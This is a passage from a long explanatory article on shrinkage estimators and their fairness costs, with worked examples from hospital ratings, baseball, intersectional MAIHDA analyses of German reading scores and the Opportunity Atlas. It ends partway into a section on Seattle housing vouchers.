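# Pooling data across demographic groups: how shrinkage estimators work and what they cost in fairness

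## How shrinkage works and when it helps a particular group

A shrinkage estimator estimates several quantities at once, such as the average test score of each ethnic group in a city. It takes the estimate from each group's own data and moves it part of the way toward a target, often the average of all the groups. It moves the estimate further for groups with fewer observations. Statisticians have used the method on hospital death rates, the effects of drugs in subgroups of patients, and batting averages. It usually lowers the total error across the groups, but its effect on the accuracy of any one group's estimate depends on how far that group's true value is from the target. Improving overall accuracy can therefore conflict with fairness. The estimate for a group that truly differs from the rest can end up close to the average, and two people with identical records can receive different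 predictions because they belong to different groups.

*What are the most important statistical ideas of the past 50 years?* (2020) traces the idea of combining local and general information back to Laplace and Gauss. Modern work on it began in 1955, when the statistician Charles Stein proved that the usual method of estimating each average from its own data can always be improved upon if there are at least three averages to estimate.

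### Raw estimates and three degrees of pooling

Suppose an agency tests a random sample of people from each of several population groups. A group's raw estimate is the average score of its sample. The group's true mean is the average the agency would find by testing every member. The two differ because chance determines who is sampled, and this difference is called sampling error. If individual scores vary around the group's mean with variance σ², the average of n people's scores has sampling variance v = σ²/n. For example, if individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, σ² is 400. An average over 400 people then has v = 1 and is typically off by about one point, while an average over 16 people has v = 25 and is typically off by about five.

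Sampling error also exaggerates the differences between groups. Each raw estimate has its own error, so the raw estimates are more spread out than the true means, and the highest estimate is probably too high.

*Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) describes three ways to estimate a program's effect at several sites. Its example is the Infant Health and Development Program, which offered home visits and intensive child care to premature and low-birth-weight infants at eight sites in the United States. Complete pooling gives one estimate for all eight sites. No pooling gives each site a separate estimate from its own children. Partial pooling gives each site an estimate between these two, closer to the overall estimate the more uncertain the site's own estimate is.

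The usual measure for choosing among them is mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth, which equals the estimate's variance plus the square of its bias. Estimates made without pooling are unbiased but have high variance in small groups. Complete pooling has little variance, but it is biased for every group whose true mean differs from the common one. Partial pooling is meant to reduce variance by more than it adds in squared bias.

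### The formula

The standard way to decide how far each estimate should move is to use a two-level hierarchical model. At the lower level, a group's raw average y varies around its true mean θ with variance v. At the upper level, the true means vary around a target m with variance A, so A measures how much the groups really differ. Both distributions are normal (bell-shaped).

An analyst who knows m, A and v then has two pieces of evidence about θ. One is the raw average, with variance v. The other is the fact that this group belongs to a population of groups centered on m, with variance A. The best combination weights each piece by the inverse of its variance, and a little algebra gives

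estimate = R × y + (1 − R) × m, where R = A/(A + v).

R is the reliability weight, the share of the final estimate that comes from the group's own data. When the groups differ a lot or the sample is large, R is close to 1 and the result is close to no pooling. When the groups hardly differ, R is close to 0 and the result is close to complete pooling. (Some authors work with the quantity B = v/(A + v), which is 1 − R, and others use the letter B for R itself.)

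Suppose the target in the testing example is 50 and A is 25, so that true group means typically lie about five points from 50. R is then 25/26, or 0.96, for the group of 400 people and 25/50, or 0.5, for the group of 16. If both groups had a raw average of 42, the agency would report 42.3 for the large group and 46 for the small one.

In practice m and A are unknown, so empirical Bayes estimates them from the same data and then treats the estimates as if they were the true values. The raw averages of equally large groups vary around m with variance A + v, so the analyst can estimate A by measuring that total variance and subtracting v. The number of groups limits how accurate this estimate can be. Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, point out that maximum likelihood, a popular way of estimating A, commonly gives exactly zero. Every group's estimate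 then moves all the way to the target, and if the target is fixed in advance, the usual formula attaches no uncertainty to the result. A fully Bayesian analysis avoids this by treating A as uncertain and averaging over its plausible values.

### Stein's result

So far the case for shrinkage rests on the assumption that true means cluster around the target. A skeptic could reply that an estimator built on clustering will naturally do well when there is clustering. Stein's result removes that assumption. The version he published in 1961 with his student Willard James uses the estimator

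estimate = m + (1 − (k − 2)v/S) × (y − m),

where k is the number of groups and S is the sum of the squared distances of all the raw averages from m. For three or more groups, the James–Stein estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the raw averages, whatever the true means are. The target m can be any value fixed beforehand, even a badly chosen one.

The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives the proof in half a page. The expected total error of the raw averages is kv. For the James–Stein estimates, it is kv minus (k − 2)²v² times the expected value of 1/S, and the amount subtracted is always positive. Intuitively, shrinking helps because noise tends to push a set of raw averages away from any fixed point, so that as a set they usually lie too far from it. If the raw averages lie far from the target, S is large, so the factor (k − 2)v/S is small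 and the estimates barely move. This is why a bad target does so little harm to the total error. The expression 1 − (k − 2)v/S is an empirical Bayes estimate of R.

The James–Stein estimator always has a lower total error than the raw averages, but the difference can be small. Efron and Morris (1975) give a ceiling on the estimator's total error that rises as the true means move away from the target. With ten groups and v = 1, the raw averages have a total error of 10. If every true mean equals the target, the James–Stein total is 2. If the squared distances of the true means from the target add up to 100, the ceiling is about 9.4, so the guaranteed reduction is only about 6 percent.

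Morris and Lysy apply shrinkage to ten hospitals with similar caseloads of around 550 patients, taken from a 1992 evaluation of coronary bypass surgery in New York. Each hospital has an index of successful outcomes, scaled so that the statewide average is about 0 and the sampling variance is 1. S is 11.62, so each index moves 8/11.62, or 68.8 percent, of the way to zero. The best hospital drops from 2.05 to 0.64 and the worst rises from −2.15 to −0.67. The total risk (expected total squared error) falls from 10 for the raw indices to an estimated 4.5. This risk can only be estimated because the hospitals' true quality is unknown, but the method of estimating it is unbiased.

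A total error of 4.5 across ten hospitals can be spread unevenly. Morris and Lysy stress that no estimator is guaranteed to beat the raw average for every group whatever the truth is, and that the James–Stein guarantee works by offsetting larger errors in some groups with smaller errors in others. They also estimate the error for each hospital under a close relative of the James–Stein rule. The estimates are below 0.4 for each of the eight hospitals in the middle, but 1.6 for the best and 1.8 for the worst, compared with 1.0 for the raw index. These estimates are rough, and several are negative, which is impossible for a squared error, but shrinkage appears to increase the error for the two hospitals that looked most unusual.

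The guarantee has several conditions, and data on demographic groups break most of them:

- The raw averages must be independent and normally distributed with equal variances. The normal shape matters least. Equal variance matters a good deal, since population groups are almost never the same size. *Adaptive Experimental Design Using Shrinkage Estimators* (2026) sets the classical estimator aside for this reason, and because its estimates are not independent.
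- The total must count every group's squared error equally. Morris and Lysy ask whether hospital administrators would agree to trade errors one for one between, say, a teaching hospital and one far from any medical center. With sufficiently unequal weights the James–Stein guarantee fails, and no shrinkage estimator beats the raw averages under every possible weighting.
- The target must not come from peeking at the data. Perlman and Chaudhuri (2012), in *Reversing the Stein Effect*, show that someone who picks a target at random from points scattered evenly around the observed values will on average increase the error. The groups' own grand average is a permitted exception. The formula then uses k − 3 in place of k − 2, and the guarantee needs at least four groups.

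The sampling variances of the 31 hospitals in the New York data differ by a factor of more than 20. With variances this unequal, estimators that keep Stein's guarantee for the unweighted total error must shrink the well-measured hospitals more than the poorly measured ones. One that Morris and Lysy applied moved the hospital with 1,340 patients, whose index was 1.84 standard errors above average, all the way to the average, but moved the hospital with 67 patients only 8 percent of the way. A hierarchical model gives a sensible pattern, moving the large hospital 44 percent of the way and the small one 93 percent. But it lowers expected error only on average over the distribution from which the true means come, not for every possible set of true means. Efron (2023), in *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator*, similarly describes giving up the "always" in Stein's guarantee in exchange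 for flexibility. Nearly everyone who shrinks estimates for groups of different sizes accepts this weaker guarantee.

### The break-even rule for one group

A member of a group will care more about that group's own estimate than about the total. If A and v are known, we can easily derive the condition under which shrinkage improves that estimate.

Let d be the distance between the group's true mean and the target. The shrunken estimate R × y + (1 − R) × m has variance R²v, because only the raw average is random and it enters with weight R. Its bias has size (1 − R)d. Its mean squared error is therefore R²v + (1 − R)²d², against v for the raw average. Shrinkage wins when

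(1 − R)²d² < (1 − R²)v.

Dividing both sides by (1 − R)² gives d² < v(1 + R)/(1 − R). Substituting R = A/(A + v) turns the right-hand side into 2A + v. So shrinkage lowers a group's error only if the squared distance of its true mean from the target is below 2A + v.

In the testing example, the group of 16 has 2A + v = 75, so it gains from shrinkage if its true mean is within about 8.7 points of 50. The group of 400 has 2A + v = 51, so it gains if its true mean is within about 7.1 points of 50. Here is what happens to each group if its true mean is 45 or 38.

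| Group | R | True mean | Error of raw average | Error after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 people | 0.96 | 45 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 400 people | 0.96 | 38 | 1 | 1.14 |
| 16 people | 0.5 | 45 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 16 people | 0.5 | 38 | 25 | 42.25 |

If the small group's true mean is 45, shrinkage halves its mean squared error. If the true mean is 38, the shrunken estimate centers on 44, and its squared bias of 36 plus its remaining variance of 6.25 give a mean squared error of 42.25, much worse than that of the noisy raw average. Shrinkage starts to hurt the large group at a smaller distance from the pooled mean, but it does little harm because that group's estimate barely moves. Only small groups can gain or lose much from shrinkage.

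If the true means follow a normal distribution with variance A, about 8 percent of the smaller groups and 15 percent of the larger ones lie beyond their limits. Shrinkage therefore seems likely to help a group about which nothing else is known. But the groups beyond their limits are the ones most different from the rest, and a small group has too little data to show reliably that it is one of them.

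Simulations show the same pattern when the analyst has to estimate A. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* reports one with ten true values, nine between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4. Across a thousand runs, shrinkage reduced the average total error from 10.12 to 8.13. The error fell for each of the first nine values but rose from 1.08 to 2.04 for the tenth.

The best-known example uses baseball. *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression*, another textbook chapter, treats 18 players' batting averages over the rest of the 1970 season as their true averages and simulates estimates from 90 at-bats each. Shrinkage cut the total mean squared error from 0.0384 to 0.0235. It made the estimates more accurate for 14 players and less accurate for the two best hitters and the two worst. The best hitter, Roberto Clemente, had a true average of 0.346, and his shrunken estimate fell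 below it in all 1,000 simulations. The chapter notes that Clemente could have complained if someone had used the estimate to set his salary.

Exceptional cases also make shrinkage less helpful for the ordinary ones, because a single distant value inflates S and every other estimate then moves less than it should. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) notes that exceptional cases reduce the overall gain.

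One partial remedy is a limited translation estimator, which caps how far any estimate may move, for instance at one standard error of the raw average. In the baseball simulation, this cap cut Clemente's typical error from 0.077 to 0.056, not far above the raw average's 0.049, and kept most of the gain for the other players. Another is to drop the assumption that the true values follow a bell curve. Efron compares estimates made with and without that assumption for 6,033 genes measured in prostate cancer patients and healthy controls. For a gene with a raw score of 4, the James–Stein estimate is 0.90, while a method that learns the shape of the distribution from the data gives 2.56, because it allows for a few large effects among thousands of negligible ones. Learning the shape in that detail requires thousands of cases. There are usually only a handful or dozens of demographic groups, so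 the cap is the more realistic protection for them.

### A penalty does the same thing as a prior

Much of the pooling in prediction models comes from adding a penalty on large coefficients to a regression, without an explicit hierarchical model. The ridge penalty adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the error that the regression minimizes, where λ sets the penalty's strength. This shrinks the coefficients in the same way a hierarchical model does.

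Give a group a coefficient b for its distance from the target, and choose b to minimize

sum of (individual score − m − b)² + λb².

Setting the derivative to zero gives b = (y − m) × n/(n + λ). Now take the hierarchical model, in which b has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance A before the data come in. (Bayesians call this a prior.) The most probable value of b given the data minimizes

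sum of (individual score − m − b)²/σ² + b²/A,

and multiplying through by σ² turns this into the ridge problem with λ = σ²/A. The factor n/(n + λ) is then n/(n + σ²/A), which equals A/(A + σ²/n), which is R.

In the testing example, λ is 400/25 = 16. The penalty has the same effect as adding 16 imaginary people to every group, all of whom scored 50. This moves the estimate for a group of 16 real people halfway from the group's own average to 50, but it moves the estimate for a group of 400 only about 4% of the way.

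The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) states the equivalence for regressions with any number of coefficients. The estimate along each direction in the data is multiplied by d²/(d² + λ), where d² is now the amount of information the data contain about that direction. Penalties on the slopes of ordinary predictors also affect group differences, but less directly. Ridge regression lacks Stein's guarantee. *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* points out that no theorem ensures an improvement for a given λ, and that there is no foolproof way to choose λ. The other common penalty, the lasso, penalizes the absolute size of coefficients instead of their squares. It can shrink a coefficient to exactly zero, which for a group's coefficient means complete pooling.

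So an analyst who penalizes a group's coefficient has made an assumption about how much groups differ, even if the software chose λ automatically.

### Exchangeability and the choice of target

Stein's theorem would hold whatever the quantities measure, even for a mix of hospital success rates, butterfly counts and sports car sales. Morris and Lysy use this example to show that choosing which estimates to pool requires another criterion. That criterion is exchangeability. Groups are exchangeable when, before seeing the data, the analyst knows nothing that distinguishes which of them will have the higher true values. Exchangeability describes what the analyst knows, so exchangeable groups can still differ greatly.

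Shrinkage fails for Clemente. Any fan knew that he had led the league over several previous seasons, so he did not belong in a pool with 17 ordinary hitters. Analysts often have similar knowledge about demographic groups. If they know that one group had far less schooling than the others, they can predict that it will score lower on a written test. An estimate that pulls the group toward the overall average ignores this information.

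One response is to limit what is pooled. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), on subgroups of patients in clinical trials, treats the terms for how patients fare in general as one exchangeable set and the terms for how the treatment's effect varies as another. It does not shrink the main treatment effect. Another response is to change the target that estimates are shrunk toward, and three kinds of target are in use.

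The overall average is the simplest. It suits groups about which the analyst knows nothing relevant in advance.

When something relevant is known about the groups, the analyst can instead shrink each group's estimate toward a value predicted from its characteristics. The prediction comes from a regression across the groups, for instance of average score on average years of schooling. Exchangeability then has to hold only for what the regression leaves unexplained. The choice of target can change whether shrinkage helps a particular group. Suppose that schooling predicts 40 for the earlier group of 16, whose true mean is 38, and that true means vary around their predictions with variance 9. R falls to 0.26, so the estimate moves a larger share of the way to its target than before, but its error is only about 3.9, compared with 42.25 under the overall average and 25 for the raw estimate. If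 the regression had wrongly predicted 52, the error would have been about 108. Strong shrinkage toward a predicted value helps a group only if the characteristics predict well for that group too.

When the estimate is for an individual, shrinkage pulls that person's noisy test score or record toward the average of their own group. The formula is the same, but A is now the variance of true values among the group's members, and v is the error variance of a single record.

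### Direct disparity and hidden mean difference

The last of these targets raises a fairness problem that does not arise when estimating group averages. Suppose a test score has a reliability weight, R, of 0.8, and two people both score 60. One belongs to a group with an average of 50, the other to a group with an average of 38. The first person's estimate is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58, and the second's is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 38 = 55.6. This 2.4-point gap is a direct disparity, which is a difference between the predictions for two people with the same record who belong to different groups. It equals (1 − R) times the difference between the group averages.

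A hidden mean difference is a real difference between group averages that the estimates or predictions understate. The group of 16 with a true mean of 38 is an example. It lies 12 points below the target, and its shrunken estimate will on average show it 6 points below. If the group had 400 members in the sample, the estimate would conceal less than half a point. The same real disadvantage can therefore be plain in a large group and half invisible in a small one. (Shrunken averages taken as a set also vary less than the true means do.)

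Whether this is a drawback depends partly on which mistake one fears. Gelman and colleagues consider it a merit. Because the estimates move toward each other, an analyst is less likely to report a difference between two groups that is only noise, and they argue that shrinkage loses less power to detect real differences than the traditional corrections do. That seems right for a long list of comparisons among similar groups, but it doesn't help a group that really is 12 points behind and needs the estimate to show it.

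Shrinkage is sometimes used to understate group differences intentionally. *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty* (2021) applies the penalty to the coefficients of sensitive attributes such as sex or race, so that those attributes account for less of the variation in the predictions. This reduces direct disparity, but it also hides any real part of the difference between the groups.

Larger samples from small groups reduce both problems in estimates of averages, but they are not a complete solution for prediction models. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that when two groups share one fitted model, data from either group can improve it for both, but the same error in the model can raise one group's expected error more than the other's if their members have different characteristics. This can happen even when the data include equal numbers of people from each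 group.

For predictions about individuals, the direct disparity and the amount by which average predictions understate the gap between the groups add up to (1 − R) times that gap. Shrinking each person's prediction toward their own group's average reproduces the full gap, so the direct disparity equals the whole sum. With one common target for everyone, the direct disparity is zero and the predictions understate the gap by that same amount. A target between the two splits the amount between them. In the example, the sum is 2.4 points for any of these targets. It falls only when R rises, either because the record becomes more reliable or because the analyst gives it more weight than its reliability warrants and accepts noisier predictions.

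## Reading scores for forty groups of German pupils

When researchers divide survey respondents by a single characteristic, each group is usually large enough for its raw average to be accurate. Dividing them by several characteristics produces many more groups, some with only a handful of members. Researchers often want these finer groups because of intersectionality, a framework introduced by the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw in 1989. It holds that disadvantages such as racism, sexism and poverty interact, so adding up the separate effects of being poor, Black and female does not capture the position of poor Black women.

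A popular way to estimate averages for such groups is multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy, or MAIHDA. The analyst groups people by every combination of the chosen characteristics and fits a hierarchical model to the groups. "Discriminatory accuracy" means how well a person's group predicts their outcome, and does not refer to unfair treatment. *Intersectional inequality in general and central obesity*, a study of British health data, credits the sociologist Clare Evans and colleagues with popularizing the approach and Juan Merlo, a professor of social medicine, with naming it.

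In 2023 Keller and colleagues applied MAIHDA to the reading scores of 5,451 German 15-year-olds in PISA 2018, an international test of school students. They sorted the pupils by sex, immigrant background, whether a parent had a university entrance certificate, and five levels of parental job status. This produced 40 groups (2 × 2 × 2 × 5) of between 3 and 512 pupils, with a median of 93. *The Statistical Advantages of Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy* (Leckie, Bell and colleagues, 2025) used these results to compare the raw averages with two kinds of shrunken average.

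### The two targets

MAIHDA involves fitting two hierarchical models. The overall-average model shrinks every group toward the average of the group means, 478 points. The variance of the true group means, A, is 1,698 in this model, so true means typically lie about 41 points from 478. Individual scores within a group vary much more, with a standard deviation of about 95 points, so differences between groups account for only 16 percent of the total variance.

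The additive model gives each group its own target by adding the separate effects of its characteristics to a starting score. The starting score is 468.4 points, for native girls whose parents have the lowest-status jobs and no university entrance certificate. Being a boy subtracts 25.6 points and being an immigrant subtracts 42.5. Having a parent with the certificate adds 29.8. Higher parental job status adds between 10.1 and 62.6, depending on the level.

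In the additive model, A measures only how far the true means lie from these predictions. It falls from 1,698 to 144, so groups typically deviate from their predictions by about 12 points. The separate effects account for 91 percent of the variation between groups. The other 9 percent comes from interactions, which are advantages or disadvantages specific to a particular combination of characteristics.

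### Group 39

Group 39 consists of immigrant boys whose parents have high-status jobs but no university entrance certificate. Only three pupils in the sample fit this description. Their raw average is 362, but an average over three pupils has a standard error of about 55 points.

In the overall-average model, the sampling variance v is 9,012/3 = 3,004, so the reliability weight R is 1,698/(1,698 + 3,004) = 0.36. The formula gives 0.36 × 362 + 0.64 × 478, or about 436, compared with the published estimate of 438. The difference is probably due to rounding and to Leckie and colleagues having to reconstruct the raw average from the published results.

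The additive model predicts 468.4 − 25.6 − 42.5 + 62.6 = 463 for this group. R is now 144/(144 + 3,007), or 0.05, so the estimate is 0.05 × 362 + 0.95 × 463 = 458.

The three estimates for these boys are therefore 362, 438 and 458. They span 96 points, which is nearly one standard deviation of individual scores and more than two years of learning by the common benchmark of about 40 points per school year.

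The additive model has the lower target (463 against 478) but gives the higher estimate, because it also puts less weight on the boys' own scores. If the target had dropped to 463 while R stayed at 0.36, the estimate would have been about 427. Instead R fell to 0.05, and the boys' own scores almost stopped counting. The overall-average model in effect adds about 5 imaginary pupils who all scored 478 to the three real ones, while the additive model adds about 62 who all scored 463. The additive model adds so many because the 40 groups follow the additive pattern closely. If groups typically deviate from their predictions by 12 points, a raw average 101 points below its prediction is almost certainly mostly noise.

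Group 39 is one of six groups with fewer than 20 pupils. In all six, the parents have jobs in the top two status levels but lack the certificate, a rare combination.

| Group | Pupils | Raw average | R, overall-average model | Estimate | Additive prediction | R, additive model | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15: immigrant girls, medium-high status | 9 | 446 | 0.63 | 459 | 479 | 0.13 | 475 |
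| 17: native girls, high status | 8 | 536 | 0.60 | 512 | 531 | 0.11 | 532 |
| 19: immigrant girls, high status | 3 | 412 | 0.36 | 456 | 489 | 0.05 | 485 |
| 35: immigrant boys, medium-high status | 11 | 471 | 0.67 | 473 | 453 | 0.15 | 456 |
| 37: native boys, high status | 14 | 463 | 0.73 | 468 | 505 | 0.18 | 497 |
| 39: immigrant boys, high status | 3 | 362 | 0.36 | 438 | 463 | 0.05 | 458 |

The three methods nearly agree for most of the other 34 groups, but in the small groups the choice of target can change the practical conclusion. Group 37's raw average and its estimate from the overall-average model are both below the average of 478, while its estimate from the additive model is well above it. An education ministry that offered extra reading help to below-average groups would include or exclude these boys depending on which model it used.

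### What the shrunken averages understate

Raw averages vary more between groups than the true means do, and shrunken averages vary less. If all groups are the same size, the raw averages have variance A + v. The overall-average model multiplies each raw average's distance from the target by R, so its estimates have variance R² × (A + v), which simplifies to R × A. This is less than A, the variance of the true means, whenever R is below 1.

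With the German variances and 10 pupils in every group, the true means would have a standard deviation of 41 points, the raw averages 51 and the shrunken averages 33. The shrunken figure is still closer to the true one than the raw figure is, and Leckie and colleagues show that the same holds for the variance at any group size. With 93 pupils per group, the shrunken averages would have a standard deviation of 40, so they would hardly understate the spread. An analyst can also avoid the understatement by reporting the model's estimate of A instead of the variance of the shrunken averages.

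The additive model preserves the spread better because it shrinks only the interactions, which are a small part of the total variance. The variance of its estimates equals the true variance minus (1 − R) times the variance of the interactions. With 10 pupils per group, the estimates would have a standard deviation of almost 40 points.

But intersectional research looks for these interactions, and the additive model estimates them with a systematic bias. On average, its estimate for a group lies closer to the additive prediction than the group's true mean does, by a share 1 − R of the distance between the two. Leckie and colleagues call this a bias "towards additivity", meaning that the estimated averages look more like a sum of separate effects than the true averages do.

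If immigrant boys with less-educated, high-status parents really scored 40 points lower than their separate characteristics predict, the additive model's estimate for a group of three pupils would on average show about 2 of those points. With 93 pupils, the median for the German groups, it would show 24, and even with 512 it would show only 36. The additive model needs 62 pupils to give a group's own data half the weight, while the overall-average model needs about 5. A group can therefore be large enough for a good estimate of its average but too small for a good estimate of the disadvantage specific to its combination of characteristics.

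### When shrinkage loses

Leckie and colleagues calculate the accuracy of the three methods with formulas instead of simulations. Their main example has groups of 10 people and outcomes with mean 0 and variance 1. Differences between groups make up 15 percent of the variance, and separate effects explain 90 percent of those differences, much as in the German data. The raw average has a mean squared error of 0.085 for every group. The formulas imply an average error across groups of 0.054 for the overall-average model and 0.013 for the additive model.

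For a group with a true mean of −0.7, however, Leckie and colleagues report an error of 0.099 under the overall-average model and 0.085 for the raw average. That group is beyond the break-even distance, as about 11 percent of groups would be in this example. Fewer than 1 percent would be beyond the additive model's break-even distance, because that model's predictions are closer to the true means.

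They add that the additive model would have a much lower error than 0.099 for the group at −0.7. That is right if the group's separate characteristics explain most of its low average. But if those characteristics predict only −0.2 and the remaining half point is specific to their combination, the additive model's error is about 0.18, the highest of the three and more than twice that of the raw average. A deviation that large would almost never occur under the example's assumptions.

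The favorable results thus depend on the assumption that the additive model is true, meaning that group differences consist of separate effects plus modest, bell-shaped deviations. Leckie and colleagues acknowledge this. They note that separate effects account for 60 to 95 percent of the variation between groups in most published applications. They also argue that the alternatives are less realistic, since using raw averages assumes that data on other groups are uninformative about a given group. When they worked through a case with one strong interaction between two characteristics, the additive model was still far more accurate than the raw averages, and adding the interaction improved it only slightly.

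This is good evidence that the additive target is usually better, but weaker evidence about the smallest groups. Their raw averages are so noisy that they contribute almost nothing to the estimate of how far groups deviate, so what the model assumes about group 39 comes almost entirely from groups with many more pupils. Leckie and colleagues accept that researchers who care more about avoiding bias than about accuracy may prefer raw averages. That option is not very attractive for a group of three, where the raw average can easily be off by 50 points in either direction.

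### False findings in simulated data

MAIHDA's supporters also recommend it because shrinkage reduces false findings. If a researcher compares hundreds of groups with the average at the usual 5 percent significance level, without shrinkage, about one in 20 will appear to differ even if none does.

In *Using Shrinkage in Multilevel Models to Understand Intersectionality*, Bell, Holman and Jones (2019) tested the supporters' claim with simulated data. They combined six income bands, two sexes, six ethnic groups and four age bands into 288 groups. Their six scenarios differed in what affected the outcome and in which model the analyst fitted. They ran each scenario 100 times at each of three sample sizes, averaging roughly 4, 35 and 347 people per group. The table gives the share of groups that wrongly appeared to differ, after allowing for the real effects in the data.

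| Real effects in the data | Analyst's method | 1,000 people | 10,000 people | 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No shrinkage | 5.2% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| None | Shrinkage to overall average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Income | Shrinkage to overall average | 1.2% | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| Income, half as strong | Shrinkage to overall average | 0.1% | 2.2% | 3.8% |
| Income | Shrinkage to prediction from income | 0 | 0 | 0 |
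| Income, plus an extra effect for the poorest in one age band | Shrinkage to prediction from income and age | 0.005% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Shrinkage did better than no shrinkage in every scenario, but it removed false findings completely only when the target included every real effect. If income has a real effect but the analyst leaves it out of the target, the differences between income bands inflate A. With the stronger income effect and 35 people per group, A is about 0.33 and v about 0.03, so R is above 0.9 and the estimates hardly move toward the target. Shrinkage is reduced for all 288 groups, including those in the middle income bands that the income effect does not change. Leaving an interaction out of the target causes the same problem on a smaller scale, because the interaction affects fewer groups.

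Bell and colleagues' verdict on the method is "OK, but". They suggest adding the separate effects of the characteristics to the target first, then the interactions between pairs, then those among three, and stopping once no variation between groups remains. But effects in the target do not shrink, so the more interactions an analyst adds, the more the original problem of false findings returns.

Bell and colleagues also disagree with a Swedish study of chronic lung disease in which three significant interactions among 96 groups were dismissed as about what chance would produce. They think the three interactions were probably real, because false findings are much rarer after shrinkage than among raw averages, where chance could explain that many.

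These simulations measured false findings but not how often shrinkage misses a real effect. The German variances give a sense of how serious that problem can be. Taking the variances as known, a group of three pupils would need a raw average about 500 points from its prediction to show a significant interaction in the additive model. For group 39, that would require an average below zero. A group of 93 pupils would need a deviation of about 25 points. Keller and colleagues found six groups whose estimates deviated from additivity by 10 points or more, but only one deviation was statistically significant. That group was native girls with well-educated parents in high-status jobs, who had the highest predicted score and did about 15 points better than predicted. The lack of significant disadvantages among the smallest groups is almost no evidence that those groups had none, since the method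 could not have detected them.

### The dispute over the model

Wilkes and Karimi (2024), in *What does the MAIHDA method explain?*, reject hierarchical models for such groups. They argue that these models suit people who share a real setting, such as a neighborhood. A combination like "Black, female and poor" is in their view only a summary of individual traits, comparable to socioeconomic status. They also object that the additive model uses the same traits both to define the groups and as predictors. This, they say, builds in collinearity, meaning that predictors overlap too much for a regression to separate their effects. They recommend ordinary regressions with interactions, or with a separate coefficient for each group.

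For group 39, a separate coefficient would give the raw average of 362, as would a regression with every possible interaction. Following this advice in full would therefore mean giving up pooling and accepting noisy estimates for the smallest groups.

Evans, Borrell and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifications on the Intersectional MAIHDA Approach*, reply that the critics misread the model. Everyone in group 39 is an immigrant, so in this model "immigrant" describes the group, much as air pollution describes a neighborhood. Researchers who study neighborhoods routinely add pollution as a predictor and don't regard its overlap with the neighborhood as a defect. Wilkes and Karimi had also called it a "red flag" that most of the variation between groups disappears once the separate effects enter the model. Evans and colleagues answer that the share that disappears is usually above 80 percent in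 published studies because most inequalities are largely additive.

The reply is correct about collinearity, because a hierarchical model is equivalent to a regression with a penalty. An ordinary regression with 40 group coefficients as well as the separate effects has infinitely many solutions that fit equally well. A penalty on the group coefficients selects the solution that attributes as much as possible to the separate effects, so the model can be estimated without trouble. But the model's division of a group's score into an additive part and a part specific to the combination depends on the penalty as well as the data, and in a small group it depends mostly on the penalty. This is the same bias toward additivity, and it is a better reason for caution than the one the critics gave.

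The two sides also disagree about how much support the critics have. Wilkes and Karimi say a growing number of researchers share their concerns. Evans and colleagues respond that one of the three works Wilkes and Karimi cite does not discuss MAIHDA, and that Lizotte, Mahendran and colleagues (2020), who had raised early doubts, changed their minds after running their own simulations. In 2022 those researchers described MAIHDA as "the preferred unbiased method" for estimating many combinations from small samples. The word "unbiased" is hard to reconcile with the formulas of Leckie and colleagues, who include both Evans and Merlo.

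Accuracy depends more on whether the groups' deviations from their predictions are exchangeable than on whether a combination of traits counts as a "setting". The additive model treats every group as equally likely to score above or below what the separate effects of its characteristics add up to. Someone who expects disadvantages to compound would reject this assumption and set a lower target for groups that face several of them. Keller and colleagues' results give little support to that expectation for German reading scores, but the groups that would test it best are often the smallest.

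For the same reason, a lack of interactions is not evidence against intersectionality. Evans and colleagues also reject that inference, but because they regard intersectionality as a framework for analysis, not a hypothesis that a regression could refute. They also stress that MAIHDA describes inequalities and does not identify their causes.

Bashir, of the University of Cambridge, agreed in a 2026 paper that the method is best understood as descriptive, but raised the separate problem that shrinkage implicitly reweights the data toward a hypothetical population in which all groups are the same size. In the German data, pupils averaged 498, but the overall-average model's target is 478. The model weights each group by 1/(A + v), so a group of 512 pupils gets less than three times the weight of a group of three, and small low-scoring groups pull the target down. With a target of 498, the formula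 would give group 39 an estimate of about 449 instead of 436.

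## Neighbourhood estimates of children's economic prospects

In the German reading data, small groups tended to score lower than large ones, but the overall-average model still shrank every group's estimate toward the same value. Estimates for American neighborhoods often show the opposite, with better outcomes in the places that have the least data. This matters in practice because housing agencies have used shrunken estimates to choose neighborhoods for low-income families to move to.

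### The Opportunity Atlas

The Opportunity Atlas is a public dataset on how children from each part of the United States fared as adults. In *The Opportunity Atlas*, Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2026) describe large differences in these outcomes between census tracts, the small areas into which the Census Bureau divides the country. Among children whose parents earned $27,000, average household income in adulthood has a standard deviation of $10,420 across tracts in the same county. Poverty rates and other traditional measures of neighborhood opportunity explain only half the variation in outcomes. About 60 percent of the variation is due to the neighborhoods themselves, so a family that moves to a tract where children did better can expect its own children to gain only part of the difference.

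The Atlas draws on anonymized records for nearly the entire US population and covers more than 70,000 tracts. Chetty and colleagues estimate earnings, incarceration rates and other outcomes in each tract separately by parental income, race and sex. This detail makes the Atlas useful for studying inequality, but it also means that some estimates are based on very few children. For example, a tract may have had many low-income families but hardly any low-income Black families.

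### Choosing neighborhoods in Seattle

In *Creating Moves to Opportunity*, Bergman, Chetty and colleagues (2024) ran a randomized trial with families in Seattle and the surrounding King County who received housing vouchers (government rent subsidies). The program offered information, money and help with the housing search to families willing to move to "high-opportunity" tracts. It raised the share who moved to such a tract from 15 to 53 percent.

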